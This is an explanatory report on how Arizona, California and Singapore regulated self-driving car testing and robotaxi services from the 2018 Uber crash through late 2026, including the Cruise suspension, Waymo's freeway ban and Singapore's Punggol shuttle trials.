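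The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking hard, so that a false alarm could clear or the safety driver could take over. By then it was too late to avoid Herzberg, and Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if doing so would only soften the impact. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented the crash or reduced its force, but Uber had switched it off during tests because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other.

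The safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for about a third of the trip, once for 26 seconds straight. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer only 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

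The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and failure to guard against their inattention as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or manager whose only job was safety. It filmed its drivers but rarely reviewed the videos. The NTSB also cited as contributing factors Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing".

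### What the crash shows about safety drivers

A rule that requires a safety driver does not ensure that the driver is watching the road. Six months before the crash, Clark told the Canadian senators that ordinary people in a car that mostly drove itself would "turn on Netflix" and could not take over at a moment's notice. He thought paid test drivers would find it much easier to stay alert.

Uber's records already contained evidence against that. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of its test drivers breaking its phone ban, though it usually checked videos of drivers only after someone reported a problem. It fired nine of them and retrained the others. The driver in Tempe had completed three weeks of training, had no disciplinary record and had earned a performance award, so checks on training and licenses would not have identified her as a risk.

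The NTSB attributed her distraction to automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop monitoring a machine that seems to work. Research in aviation and other fields has found that people are worse at catching failures when failures are rare. As self-driving software improves, safety drivers therefore tend to pay less attention, even while the car still needs them.

This explanation only partly fits Uber's case, because its cars failed fairly often. In Arizona they were missing a target of 13 miles between driver interventions, according to New York Times reporting cited by 12 News. But an average can hide long stretches without trouble, and this driver had completed the same 11-mile loop 73 times in self-driving mode. Drivers can evidently lose concentration long before a system becomes reliable.

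The crash is better evidence for supporting safety drivers with other protections than for removing them, because an attentive person could probably have saved Herzberg where the software alone failed. Uber added such protections when it returned to public roads in Pittsburgh in December 2018. It put two people in each car, installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and kept to 25 mph.

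Pennsylvania included some of this in its guidance for developers in July 2018, and officials there told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced them. For tests above 25 mph, the state asked for either a second person in the front or extra training for a single driver. It also asked developers how they would deal with fatigue and inattention. Applying was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied, and Pennsylvania asked each of them for more information before approving it.

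A similar application in Arizona might have exposed Uber's weak supervision, but only if officials had asked how the company enforced its policies. On paper, Uber already had a ban on phones, a drug-testing policy and cameras in its cars. The NTSB acknowledged that no comprehensive study had examined whether any state's rules made testing safer.

### Suspension and recommendations

Uber stopped its tests in every city the day after the crash. Ducey at first sounded defensive, telling 12 News that "we have tragedies every day on our roads with humans in the car". On March 26 he called the crash "an unquestionable failure" and suspended Uber's testing in the state, as Automotive Fleet's *Arizona Halts Uber's Autonomous Testing* (2018) reported. Uber closed its Tempe operation in May.

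The suspension applied to Uber alone. Other developers could still test with one safety driver, without applying and without any outside check on whether that driver was watching the road. In October 2018, Ducey ordered the creation of the Institute for Automated Mobility, a research body that would also help develop policy recommendations. According to the Arizona Daily Star, Adams maintained that allowing the tests had not been wrong.

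The NTSB published its findings in November 2019 and criticized Arizona for not changing its testing requirements since the crash. It recommended that the state require every developer to apply for a permit with a plan for managing crash risks and inattentive safety drivers, and have a group of experts evaluate each application before granting one. The recommendation was not binding. The board also urged the national association of motor vehicle administrators to promote the same two steps in other states, and asked NHTSA to require safety assessments from developers and evaluate them. It told Uber to finish building a formal safety management system, work the company expected to take until 2024.

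### The 2021 law and the rules in 2026

Arizona's legislature adopted neither recommendation when it passed a law on self-driving cars. House Bill 2813 became law on March 24, 2021, according to LegiScan's *AZ HB2813* (2021), and took effect that September. The House had passed it 59 to 0. The bill turned much of Ducey's 2018 order into statute.

Under the Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles*, a car with a licensed driver who can take over needs no special permission. For a driverless car, the company must submit the same kind of written statement as in 2018 and, before it starts operating, a plan that tells the police how to deal with the car. If either document is missing, the transport department can order the cars off the road until the company submits it.

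The law also limits what officials can do, according to the Arizona State Senate's *autonomous vehicles*, a fact sheet prepared while the bill was before the Senate. Cities and counties may not impose taxes, fees or other requirements on automated driving systems, though airports may charge for use of their facilities. Only the transport and public safety departments may make or enforce state rules for fully autonomous cars, and those rules must not be "unreasonable or unduly burdensome".

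If evidence suggests that a car is "not in safe mechanical condition", the transport department can ask the company for information and then give notice that it intends to suspend or restrict the car's registration. The company can certify that it has fixed the problem or ask for a hearing, and it can challenge the result in court.

According to the fact sheet, the bill made its procedures the only way for the department to restrict a self-driving car. In 2018, Ducey had simply told the department to suspend Uber. After a similar crash today, officials would need grounds under the statute, and a company could argue that a car whose software misjudged a pedestrian was still in safe mechanical condition. The legislature gave the department clearer powers than it had before the crash, but probably made it harder to stop a company's tests quickly.

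These terms remained in the statute in mid-2026. The legislature's main addition, in 2022, was a category for low-speed vehicles that carry neither a driver nor passengers, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*. The Goldwater Institute, a free-market group that supports Arizona's approach, counts 13 companies that have the state's permission to test and operate, and calls the data they must report minimal. Companies get this permission by filing papers, and the statute does not require anyone to evaluate their software.

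Arizona applies these requirements equally to testing and deployment. A company carrying paying passengers in driverless cars must also follow the state's rules for ride-hailing services, but Arizona has no requirements comparable to California's on mileage and safety cases. In 2025, slides from Arizona's transport department still listed the "regulatory environment" among the reasons for companies to choose the state, alongside the climate and the roads.

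## What has California allowed and withdrawn since 2018?

The California DMV issued its first permit for driverless testing to Waymo in October 2018, seven months after the fatal Uber crash in Tempe. Sixty other companies had permission to test with safety drivers, according to Coren's *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars* (2018). Coren also described a crash that June in which a Waymo safety driver fell asleep and accidentally switched off the software. Uber's driver in Tempe had also stopped watching the road.

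### From free rides to paid rides

Waymo also needed permission from the CPUC, the state's utilities commission, to carry passengers. In 2018 the CPUC created pilot programs in which companies could give free rides, with or without a safety driver. On November 23, 2020, it adopted its deployment decision, D.20-11-046, which let companies charge fares and let strangers share a car.

To charge for driverless rides, a company first needed a deployment permit from the DMV. It then had to run at least one representative car on California roads for 30 days and plan how to tell passengers that nobody was driving and get their consent. It also had to write a safety plan covering how passengers would find the right car, reach the company during a trip, and stay safe if someone threatened them. The CPUC asked for regular reports but set no targets for crashes, blocked traffic or any other measure of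 performance. It said it would reconsider targets when the industry was more mature.

The first paid services were limited. The California DMV let Waymo operate commercially in parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties, on roads with speed limits up to 65 mph. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, could charge for driverless rides from about June 2022, but only at night and in less congested parts of San Francisco, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise, Waymo Face Pivotal Vote in San Francisco*.

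### The vote of August 10, 2023

Both companies then asked the CPUC to let them charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The commission postponed the vote twice before holding it on August 10, 2023. The table shows what the companies could do in the city before and after the vote, based on the CPUC's announcement (2023).

| Service in San Francisco | Cruise before | Waymo before | Both after |
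|---|---|---|---|
| Paid rides with a safety driver | Whole city, all hours | Whole city, all hours | Same |
| Free rides without a driver | Whole city, all hours | Whole city, all hours | Same |
| Paid rides without a driver | Some areas, 10 pm to 6 am | Not allowed | Whole city, all hours |

The commissioners changed only the last row. Driverless cars were already on the city's streets day and night, so other road users faced the risk before the vote. But fares gave the companies a reason to add cars. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had told investors in July that San Francisco could absorb at least several thousand of the company's cars, when Cruise had 390. The CPUC did not limit the size of either company's fleet.

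In *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), the CPUC limited its review of Waymo's application to whether the application was complete and whether the passenger safety plan was reasonable. It found both requirements met and approved the application. The CPUC refused to change the area or hours that the DMV had approved, because the DMV decides whether a car can drive safely.

San Francisco's transport agencies had asked for much more in January 2023. They urged the CPUC to keep paid driverless cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and to let fleets grow only in set steps. They also wanted new measures of readiness, with the results public for at least 30 days before each expansion. CPUC staff declined to treat the city's letter as a formal protest because the commission's rules do not allow a protest to reopen an earlier decision or rest purely on policy objections.

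The CPUC began working on better reporting requirements in May 2023 but approved Waymo's expansion before finishing them. It acknowledged that the industry had grown considerably since 2020 and that its existing requirements might not reveal new safety problems. There was a fair argument for approval, because Waymo had met the rules in force and its driverless cars had not been in a collision in California that injured anyone. But the CPUC had written those rules itself, and it could modify or suspend any permit.

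### The fire department's 55 reports

Three days before the vote, San Francisco's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, told a CPUC hearing that her staff had written 55 reports of driverless cars interfering with emergency work. San Francisco (2023) summarized the reports in its later application for a rehearing. Some cars had blocked fire stations, so the department had to send another crew from farther away. Others had forced fire engines to reverse or drive around the block. Cars had also entered emergency scenes and hit or nearly hit firefighters and their equipment.

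Cruise cars had run over fire hoses at least twice, according to a motion that San Francisco (2023) filed in August. An empty hose can catch in a car's wheel and sweep firefighters off their feet, while a full one can burst and cut off the water. During a drill, a Cruise car badly damaged the fittings that supply several hoses. On July 26 another Cruise car drove into an active fire scene, and the company took 30 minutes to direct it out remotely.

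Firefighters had no quick way to give a car instructions. They could phone the company or try to talk to its remote staff through the car's window, but most did not carry phones on emergency calls. Nicholson testified that a fire can double in size in one minute. Waymo told the CPUC that it had retrieved cars after 58 unexpected stops, taking 10 minutes on average. Cruise reported an average of 14 minutes for 177 stops. Each company had decided for itself which stops to count.

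The reports are good evidence of a danger that crash statistics miss, since a car can delay a fire engine without hitting anything. They are weaker evidence of how common the problem was, because San Francisco did not know how many miles the cars had driven. The city had said in January that most of the incidents it had recorded did not involve Waymo, but it could not tell whether Waymo's cars drove better or drove less.

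The CPUC called the city's examples "anecdotes" and found they were not enough to change its conclusions. Yet no state or federal rule required the companies to report these incidents, so the city depended on accounts from firefighters, transit workers and passers-by. The CPUC could have required the companies to provide the data it faulted the city for lacking.

### Why one commissioner voted no

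Mission Local (2023) reported that the commissioners approved each application by 3 votes to 1, with one member absent, after six and a half hours of public comment. Genevieve Shiroma, who voted against both, had asked her colleagues to wait until November 1 so the companies could explain how they would keep their cars from interfering at emergency scenes. She said the CPUC did not have enough information to fully evaluate the service's safety, especially its effect on first responders.

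John Reynolds, a commissioner who had previously worked for Cruise, voted yes. He agreed that the CPUC did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but he believed the technology could make roads safer. He and Shiroma disagreed mainly about whether to let the companies expand in the meantime, because Shiroma wanted an answer about emergencies first.

### San Francisco's challenges

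On August 16 the city asked the CPUC for a stay, which would have suspended the approvals while the commission considered a rehearing. The city had to show that it would suffer serious harm without a stay, that it was likely to win, and that this harm outweighed the harm a delay would do to the companies.

The day after the vote, ten Cruise cars stalled on three streets in San Francisco's North Beach. Cruise blamed a music festival more than four miles away for limiting the bandwidth its cars needed to communicate with remote staff. The city argued that such failures would cause more trouble downtown at rush hour, and it cited a study of its main transit tunnel in which a 15-minute delay led to two and a half hours of further disruption.

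In its application for a rehearing, filed on September 11, San Francisco made three arguments. It said the CPUC had used an informal procedure that produced too little evidence. It also argued that the commission had failed in its legal duty to protect passengers and the public, since it attached no conditions to deal with hazards it had itself acknowledged. Finally, it said that state law required a study of the environmental effects of putting many more cars on the streets.

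When the CPUC approved Waymo's service, it said it remained concerned about "potential risks, known and unknown" as fleets grew, which supported the complaint about conditions. The environmental argument depended more on Cruise's growth plans, which the company never carried out. A stay would not have taken driverless cars off the streets, because both companies could have continued to offer free driverless rides. Waymo kept its approval, but Cruise lost its permits less than eleven weeks after the vote.

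### The Cruise collision

At about 9:30 pm on October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk at Fifth and Market streets in San Francisco. She fell into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. The car then began pulling over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

The car had not recognized that someone was trapped beneath it, NBC Bay Area reported. Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible, and San Francisco had complained about driverless cars that blocked traffic instead.

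The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) and the CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) give this account of what Cruise disclosed:

- **October 3:** Cruise showed the DMV and the California Highway Patrol a video that ended when the car first stopped. By phone, it told a CPUC analyst about the collision but left out the dragging.
- **October 5:** The CPUC asked for more information, including video.
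- **October 13:** The DMV received the full video. It had asked for it after another government agency mentioned the car's further movement.
- **October 19:** Cruise gave the CPUC the full video.
- **October 24:** The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise wrote on its blog that it had "proactively shared information" with its regulators, including the full video.

The California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit on two legal grounds. It said that the cars were "not safe for the public's operation", because they might not respond properly when a crash involved a pedestrian, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. For the driverless testing permit, it found that Cruise had created an unreasonable risk to the public and that safety required an immediate suspension (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023).

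Cruise could still test with safety drivers. The suspension had no end date, and the company had to satisfy the DMV that it had fixed the problems before it could get its permits back.

The DMV knew the day after the crash that a Cruise car had run over a pedestrian, but left Cruise's permits in force. It suspended them 11 days after it received the rest of the video. That timing suggests that the dragging and Cruise's silence about it mattered more than the first impact. These two factors are hard to separate, because Cruise left out the dragging, which the DMV then judged unsafe.

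### The penalties and the end of Cruise's service

The DMV's action automatically suspended Cruise's permission from the CPUC to run its driverless service. In December 2023 the CPUC ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be penalized for misleading the commission. Under the CPUC's rules, leaving out essential facts could count as misleading it even if Cruise had not intended to deceive anyone.

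Cruise offered to pay $75,000 for withholding the full story. In January 2024 a CPUC judge asked why it should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had done so. In June the commission approved the higher amount and required Cruise to send it more collision reports, according to Claims Journal (2024).

Claims Journal called this the maximum penalty, which was true under the law on passenger carriers. The CPUC had also raised the possibility of using a law with penalties of up to $100,000 per offense, but that law covers public utilities and applies only where no other penalty exists. In 2024, Cruise also paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 federal criminal fine over incomplete reports of the crash.

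These sums were small for a subsidiary of General Motors, and losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. It never resumed driverless service in California. In December 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

### Why Waymo kept its permits

The DMV issues a separate permit to each company, and it suspended Cruise over Cruise's own cars and conduct. It had no such findings against Waymo, which used different software. The DMV had also acted against a single company before, when it withdrew Pony.ai's permit after one of the company's test cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021, according to a California Assembly committee paper. Arizona had likewise suspended only Uber after the death in Tempe.

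Suspending only one company gives the others a reason to be careful and honest. A ban on all driverless cars would have punished Waymo for Cruise's omission. But San Francisco had reported some of the same problems with both companies, including slow communication with firefighters and cars that entered construction zones. Both had also received their permits under rules that did not require an independent driving test.

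In *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu welcomed the suspension and again called on the CPUC to reverse the unlimited expansion of driverless cars. The CPUC let Waymo continue operating.

The DMV then widened the area where Waymo's cars could drive, and the company planned to open in San Diego in mid-2026 once it had the CPUC's permission, CBS News reported. CPUC staff approved another application from Waymo, its fourth advice letter, on August 14, 2026.

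### The April 2026 rules

The DMV took longer to change the rules for every company. It published a draft in August 2024, ten months after it suspended Cruise, and adopted the final version on April 28, 2026. Some of the new duties implemented Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 state law, and addressed several of the complaints San Francisco had made in 2023.

| Problem | San Francisco's complaint in 2023 | California's rules from 2026 |
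|---|---|---|
| Reaching the company | Firefighters had to phone or talk through a car window | Company must respond to first responders within 30 seconds |
| Emergency scenes | Cars drove in and were slow to leave | Local emergency officials can close an area, and the company must direct its cars out within two minutes |
| Traffic violations | City lacked the tools to enforce traffic law | Police can send the company a notice of noncompliance |
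| Missing data | Companies did not have to report cars blocking traffic | Companies report stranded cars, hard braking, system failures and mileage |
| Growth | CPUC set no limit on fleets | DMV can restrict fleet size, area, speed or weather for safety reasons |

The emergency response duties took effect on July 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. They gave local officials some direct control over driverless cars, which the DMV had refused to give cities in 2017. Officials have that control only during an emergency, and a city still cannot refuse a service or limit its fleet.

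The DMV also set license and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants. In 2018, it had left their training to the companies. Companies must now give first responders a way to manually override a car's controls.

The most important loosening was for trucks over 10,000 pounds, which companies can now run without a driver. In 2023 the governor had vetoed a bill that would have required a person inside them. A company must first complete 500,000 test miles with a safety driver, then another 500,000 without one before commercial use. These requirements are ten times those for cars.

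Driverless trucks may use local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less only on a direct route between places such as freight hubs, warehouses and fuel stations. The California DMV had planned to make companies list all their specific routes, but dropped the plan after the companies objected to the burden. The new rules also allow self-driving buses for up to 15 people, if a public body or university runs the service or works with the company that does.

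The DMV no longer requires companies to file annual disengagement reports for any test vehicles. The agency said the reports counted routine and precautionary takeovers and gave little insight into safety. A company must instead report when a test driver takes over because a malfunction or loss of performance has left the system unable to drive reliably.

The old counts were a poor way to compare companies, since a cautious safety driver could make a good car look bad. But a precautionary takeover can also be an early sign of bad software. Uber's car in Tempe had working sensors but misjudged what they detected. If a safety driver had taken over early, a company might have recorded the takeover as a precaution and left it out of its reports. The new rule depends more on each company's judgment about why its driver took over.

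The DMV also narrowed the safety case requirement while revising the rules. A company must describe how its evidence supports its claim that the car is safe, but it does not have to submit all of that evidence, which the agency said could be highly technical and very long. The DMV can request specific information about incidents on public roads, so its oversight will depend partly on knowing what to request.

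### Waymo's removal from the freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides around San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2025. On May 18, 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones. The DMV imposed restrictions and Waymo made corrections, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). In June, the company recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis to keep them out of freeway construction zones.

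The corrections did not solve the problem. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on Highway 280 tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reported that the order applied to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. The DMV found that repeatedly driving into zones with workers and equipment posed an "imminent hazard to public safety".

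The DMV acted within six days of the Burlingame incident, which involved no injuries or collisions, even though the "imminent hazard" test introduced that April had looked harder to meet than the old one. Its new power to restrict part of a service may have made this easier, since it could remove Waymo's cars from freeways without stopping rides on city streets. The DMV also did not accuse Waymo of hiding anything, as it had accused Cruise in 2023.

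In 2023, before the CPUC let Waymo charge for driverless rides, San Francisco reported that the company's cars were entering construction zones. When it approved the paid service, the CPUC wrote that minor incidents "may be important leading indicators" of serious ones. The city's complaints identified a type of mistake worth measuring as the service grew, but the CPUC had not required companies to count it. The complaints did not predict the freeway failures, because they were about local streets and Waymo changed its software many times in the following three years.

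Waymo said the Route 101 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The company paused its freeway rides elsewhere in the country while it reviewed their performance. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, Aguilar Prieto reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). The pause was its second halt to freeway rides that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

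The DMV said it would keep the restriction until Waymo showed it had fixed the problems. As of early December 2026, no one had reported that the agency had lifted it.

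## How did Singapore loosen its rules, and how do China and Britain compare?

In Singapore, one national agency, the Land Transport Authority (LTA), decides which self-driving vehicles may use the roads, on what routes, and with whom on board. Singapore started trials early, but the LTA has been slow to allow vehicles without a safety driver. In 2016 the ride-hailing company Grab and the start-up nuTonomy ran robotaxi trials in a business park. Kok (2025), in *Tough questions lie ahead as Singapore accelerates push for driverless vehicles*, calls these trials the world's first. The companies never started the full service they hoped for. Ten years later, Grab was carrying passengers in self-driving shuttles in Punggol, a residential district, with a safety operator on board.

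### The 2017 law

In February 2017, Singapore's Parliament amended the Road Traffic Act, which had been written for vehicles with human drivers. The amendment let the transport minister make special rules for self-driving trials and exempt them from ordinary rules that did not fit, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox. The amendment defined a self-driving system as one that could work without a human controlling or even monitoring it. Parliament, like California's legislature, therefore allowed for driverless vehicles long before its regulator was ready to approve them.

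The government planned to keep the sandbox for five years and then either write a permanent law or ask for more time. It still had no permanent law in December 2026. The sandbox lets LTA set the conditions of each trial without returning to Parliament, which is useful when the technology changes quickly, but it also gives the public few fixed rules to hold the agency to.

According to the Land Transport Authority's *Autonomous Vehicles*, for every trial a company must insure against injury and damage to others and fit each vehicle with a "black box" that records data for investigators. Vehicles that use footpaths, such as some sweeping robots, come under a different law, and their operators need an exemption from the minister.

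Singapore also has a provisional national standard for self-driving vehicles, Technical Reference 68 (TR 68), which the government's standards agency published in January 2019. Its four parts cover basic driving behavior, safety, cybersecurity and data formats. TR 68 gives developers and officials a common description of good practice, but a vehicle that follows it must still pass tests before a company gets permission to drive it.

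### The Milestone tests

Singapore used a single test center, so it avoided the inconsistency among testers that had led the California DMV to drop its third-party driving test. In August 2016 the government and Nanyang Technological University set up the Centre of Excellence for Testing and Research of Autonomous Vehicles (CETRAN), which opened a two-hectare track in November 2017 with junctions, signs and signals like those on Singapore's streets. The Land Transport Authority (LTA) and CETRAN designed the assessments with advice from the traffic police, and every self-driving vehicle must go through them before it drives on public roads.

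The Land Transport Authority's *Look Ma, No Hands!* (2021) compared the track to the circuit where learner drivers take their test. It said the Milestone tests covered driving at night and in wet weather, and that vehicles meant for more complex places also went through simulations and road tests. It described safety operators staying on board to take control in an emergency, but the authority has since added a way to remove them.

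A company now follows one of two tracks. The "developmental" track is for technology that is still maturing, and the operator must stay on board throughout. The "deployable" track can lead to operation with nobody on board. The table shows the main assessments.

| Assessment | What it covers | What a pass allows |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone 1 | Basic maneuvers on the closed track | Road trials with an operator on board |
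| Milestone 2 | Documents, simulation, advanced maneuvers on the track, and driving on roads | Trials in heavy traffic or at complex junctions, with an operator on board |
| Remote operations | The remote operators' equipment, setup and procedures | Progress towards driverless service |
| Deployment readiness | Data collected over a period on the approved route, with an operator on board | Driverless service, once the company has passed the other steps on the deployable track |

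On the deployable track, the company must also demonstrate the vehicle at the site and let officials review how it will manage the service. To enter this track, it needs a realistic plan for using the vehicle and a vehicle model with a "strong track record" of similar work by several vehicles over at least a year. A company on the developmental track can switch to the deployable track after it passes Milestone 2, keeps a good record for a fixed period, and presents a viable plan.

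LTA does not list Milestone 2 among the steps for a company that enters the deployable track directly. A record from another country can therefore replace Singapore's harder driving test. The readiness assessment partly makes up for this, because it takes place on the actual route and also tests the remote operators. But the value of a foreign record depends on the conditions in which the vehicle drove, and a year on quiet roads would be weak evidence that it can handle a busy junction in Singapore.

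These assessments give LTA evidence that California did not ask for in 2018. But LTA's public description gives no minimum distance or maximum number of failures for the readiness assessment, so outsiders cannot tell how hard it is to pass.

### The shuttles in Punggol

In 2021 LTA expected to begin pilot services in Punggol and two other districts in the early 2020s. Companies began running shuttles on fixed routes in Punggol in September 2025, according to the Ministry of Transport's *Automated & autonomous vehicles*. The routes connect housing estates with train stations, clinics and shops. Grab runs two of them with vehicles from the Chinese company WeRide, and the taxi and bus company ComfortDelGro runs the third.

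The companies first drove without passengers to prepare the vehicles for the roads and teach staff how the vehicles behaved. Grab started carrying invited residents on January 12, 2026. Its shuttles had driven more than 25,000 km (about 15,500 miles) in self-driving mode by late February and carried around 740 people by early March, according to the Land Transport Authority's *Autonomous Shuttle Services in Punggol Open for Public Rides* (2026). The authority cited these figures when it announced that anyone could register for a free ride from April 1, and said that 99 percent of riders would recommend the service.

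ComfortDelGro's shuttles began carrying invited passengers in April and opened to the public on June 22, as Wong (2026) reported in *ComfortDelGro begins free autonomous shuttle rides in Punggol*.

Fares took longer to introduce. LTA had expected Grab to charge S$4 per passenger from the middle of 2026. In July it announced that the companies would improve the service first, according to AsiaOne's *Grab to pilot direct route services for self-driving shuttles in Punggol* (2026). CNA's *Grab to pilot on-demand autonomous vehicle service in Punggol* (2026) reported that Grab would let trial riders book a direct trip between any two existing stops, then open this service to the public and charge for it in the fourth quarter. In early November, Grab was still testing a new route for the direct service.

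### Has the safety officer gone?

In Punggol, the safety officer was still on board in November 2026, seven months after public rides began. According to Kok, the government had said before the service started that remote operators would replace the officers only once it had established that the technology was safe enough, but it did not set a date. In September, CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions* (2026) described people who still did the job, which included giving feedback on how the vehicles drove.

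Singapore's first passenger service without an officer was at Resorts World Sentosa, a resort on an island off the main island. WeRide announced in July 2025 that its shuttle had begun running there with no company staff on board, after about a year of service with an officer. The change shows that LTA was willing to remove the officer one route at a time. Officers may still be needed in Punggol, where the streets are much harder to drive than a short loop around a resort.

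LTA intended public buses to follow a similar path. In January 2025, it planned to test six self-driving buses on two routes from mid-2026, first with a safety operator on board and later with a remote one, according to The Star's *Singapore to trial self-driving public buses from mid-2026* (2025). It might have bought 14 more. In October 2026, LTA dropped the plan in favor of smaller trials, describing a "phased and calibrated approach", according to AsiaOne's *LTA drops plan to trial driverless buses on 2 SBS Transit routes* (2026).

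### The Edgedale Plains collision

On January 17, 2026, a ComfortDelGro shuttle hit a road divider on Edgedale Plains, a street in Punggol, during a road test. The company had not yet begun carrying passengers. LTA stopped the company's self-driving tests for what it called a safety timeout and reviewed the collision with ComfortDelGro.

The Land Transport Authority's *LTA Media Statement on Incident at Edgedale Plains on 17 January 2026* (2026) attributed the incident to the handover from software to human. The shuttle had detected an object that was "not on the road" and moved into the next lane as a precaution. The safety officer saw no obvious reason for the move and took manual control, which switched off self-driving mode, but could not complete the maneuver in time. The reviewers simulated the same drive without the takeover and found that the shuttle would probably have changed lanes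 safely and continued.

People who argue for safety officers usually assume that a human takeover will not make things worse. The officer in Punggol was paying attention, unlike Uber's driver in Tempe, but still did not know why the vehicle was changing lanes. An officer who waits to find out may take over too late if the software is wrong.

The collision weakens the case for relying on an officer, but it is poor evidence for removing one. It was one minor crash, and the finding is based on a simulation that the regulator ran with the company. LTA's wording also does not make clear whether the sensors detected something beside the road or something that did not exist. If nothing was there, a software error started the sequence, and the officer had good reason to be suspicious.

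LTA kept the officers. LTA and ComfortDelGro reviewed when an officer should intervene and how to switch between self-driving and manual control, and ComfortDelGro resumed its tests on January 30. Telling the officer what the vehicle has detected and is about to do might also help.

### The near miss in November

An incident ten months later gave a stronger reason to keep someone on board. A Grab shuttle was turning left at a green light in Punggol when a girl, who also had a green light, stepped onto the crossing in front of it. Chen (2026), in *AV on trial in Punggol nearly hits girl*, reported that a video drew more than 260,000 views on Facebook. In the video, the shuttle slows but passes in front of the girl, who stops, and a woman pulls her away.

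LTA said in preliminary findings that the shuttle had detected both pedestrians and tracked them while they stood still. When the girl started to cross, the shuttle began to brake and steer away, and then the safety operator took over, kept braking and steered farther from her. The findings do not show whether the shuttle would have avoided her on its own, but a simulation like the one for Edgedale Plains could help answer that. This matters because operators' takeovers are part of the safety record that LTA will use to decide whether shuttles can run without an operator on board.

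LTA told Grab to stop testing at such junctions until the investigation ended, and said it would review whether the vehicles should respond differently. It also reminded pedestrians to wait until traffic had completely stopped. That advice is sensible, but the girl had a green light, and a self-driving vehicle has to cope with children who do not wait.

After a second near miss, Punggol residents told CNA that they were worried but open to letting the trials continue (*Punggol residents concerned about AV safety after two near misses*, 2026). Parents of young children were the most concerned.

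### The first public safety figures

LTA published its first quarterly report on self-driving vehicles on December 4, 2026. Singapore had approved 30 vehicles, 24 of them for passengers, and they had driven 189,300 km (about 118,000 miles) by the end of September, according to Xinhua's *Singapore's autonomous vehicles travel 189,300 km in first 9 months of 2026* (2026). They had provided 35,600 rides, and no one had been hurt.

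The report described seven incidents between July and December 3. LTA found that the self-driving vehicle was not at fault in two. Lim (2026) reported in *Seven autonomous vehicle incidents flagged in LTA's first report* that LTA considered two of the seven to be breaches of traffic rules. The four incidents from the last quarter were still under investigation, according to *陆交局发首份自驾车季度报告 今年来七起事故未造成人员伤亡* (2026), an article in Lianhe Zaobao, Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper.

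Wong (2026) described the same figures much more favorably in *Singapore autonomous vehicles complete 35,600 rides accident-free in 9M 2026*, writing that the vehicles had "zero accidents" from January to September. That is hard to reconcile with the January collision at Edgedale Plains, unless "accidents" here means only crashes that hurt someone.

Grab's vehicles drove 123,000 km (about 76,000 miles) in those nine months, and ComfortDelGro's drove 54,500 km (about 34,000 miles). Only Grab would have met California's 50,000-mile minimum for driverless testing. Neither company has driven far enough to estimate its rate of serious crashes, because human drivers typically travel much farther than 189,300 km between crashes that injure someone.

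LTA also surveyed 2,330 passengers in the third quarter, and 98 percent said they felt safe. However, passengers cannot judge from a smooth ride how the vehicle would react to a child at a crossing.

Even so, the quarterly report gives the public information that Arizona never required and that California's utilities commission lacked when it let robotaxis expand in 2023. LTA said it wanted people to see individual incidents in the context of the whole service.

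### Why the government wants the vehicles

Singapore's government has been open about its reasons. In August 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that bus drivers were becoming harder to recruit and that two-thirds of taxi drivers were 60 or older, according to AsiaOne's *NDR 2026* (2026). The transport ministry also expects self-driving vehicles to create better-paid jobs and connect estates more directly with nearby services. The Star also reported that the government was leading the effort because it wanted to attract foreign investors.

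So far the trials have used more labor than they have saved. Lianhe Zaobao reported that they had created 150 full-time jobs, including safety operators and remote operators, or five for every approved vehicle. Some of that work is needed only to start the service. But self-driving shuttles can ease the driver shortage only if they run without safety operators and each remote operator can supervise several vehicles. Because easing the shortage is the government's main motive, it has a reason to want safety operators removed regardless of the safety data.

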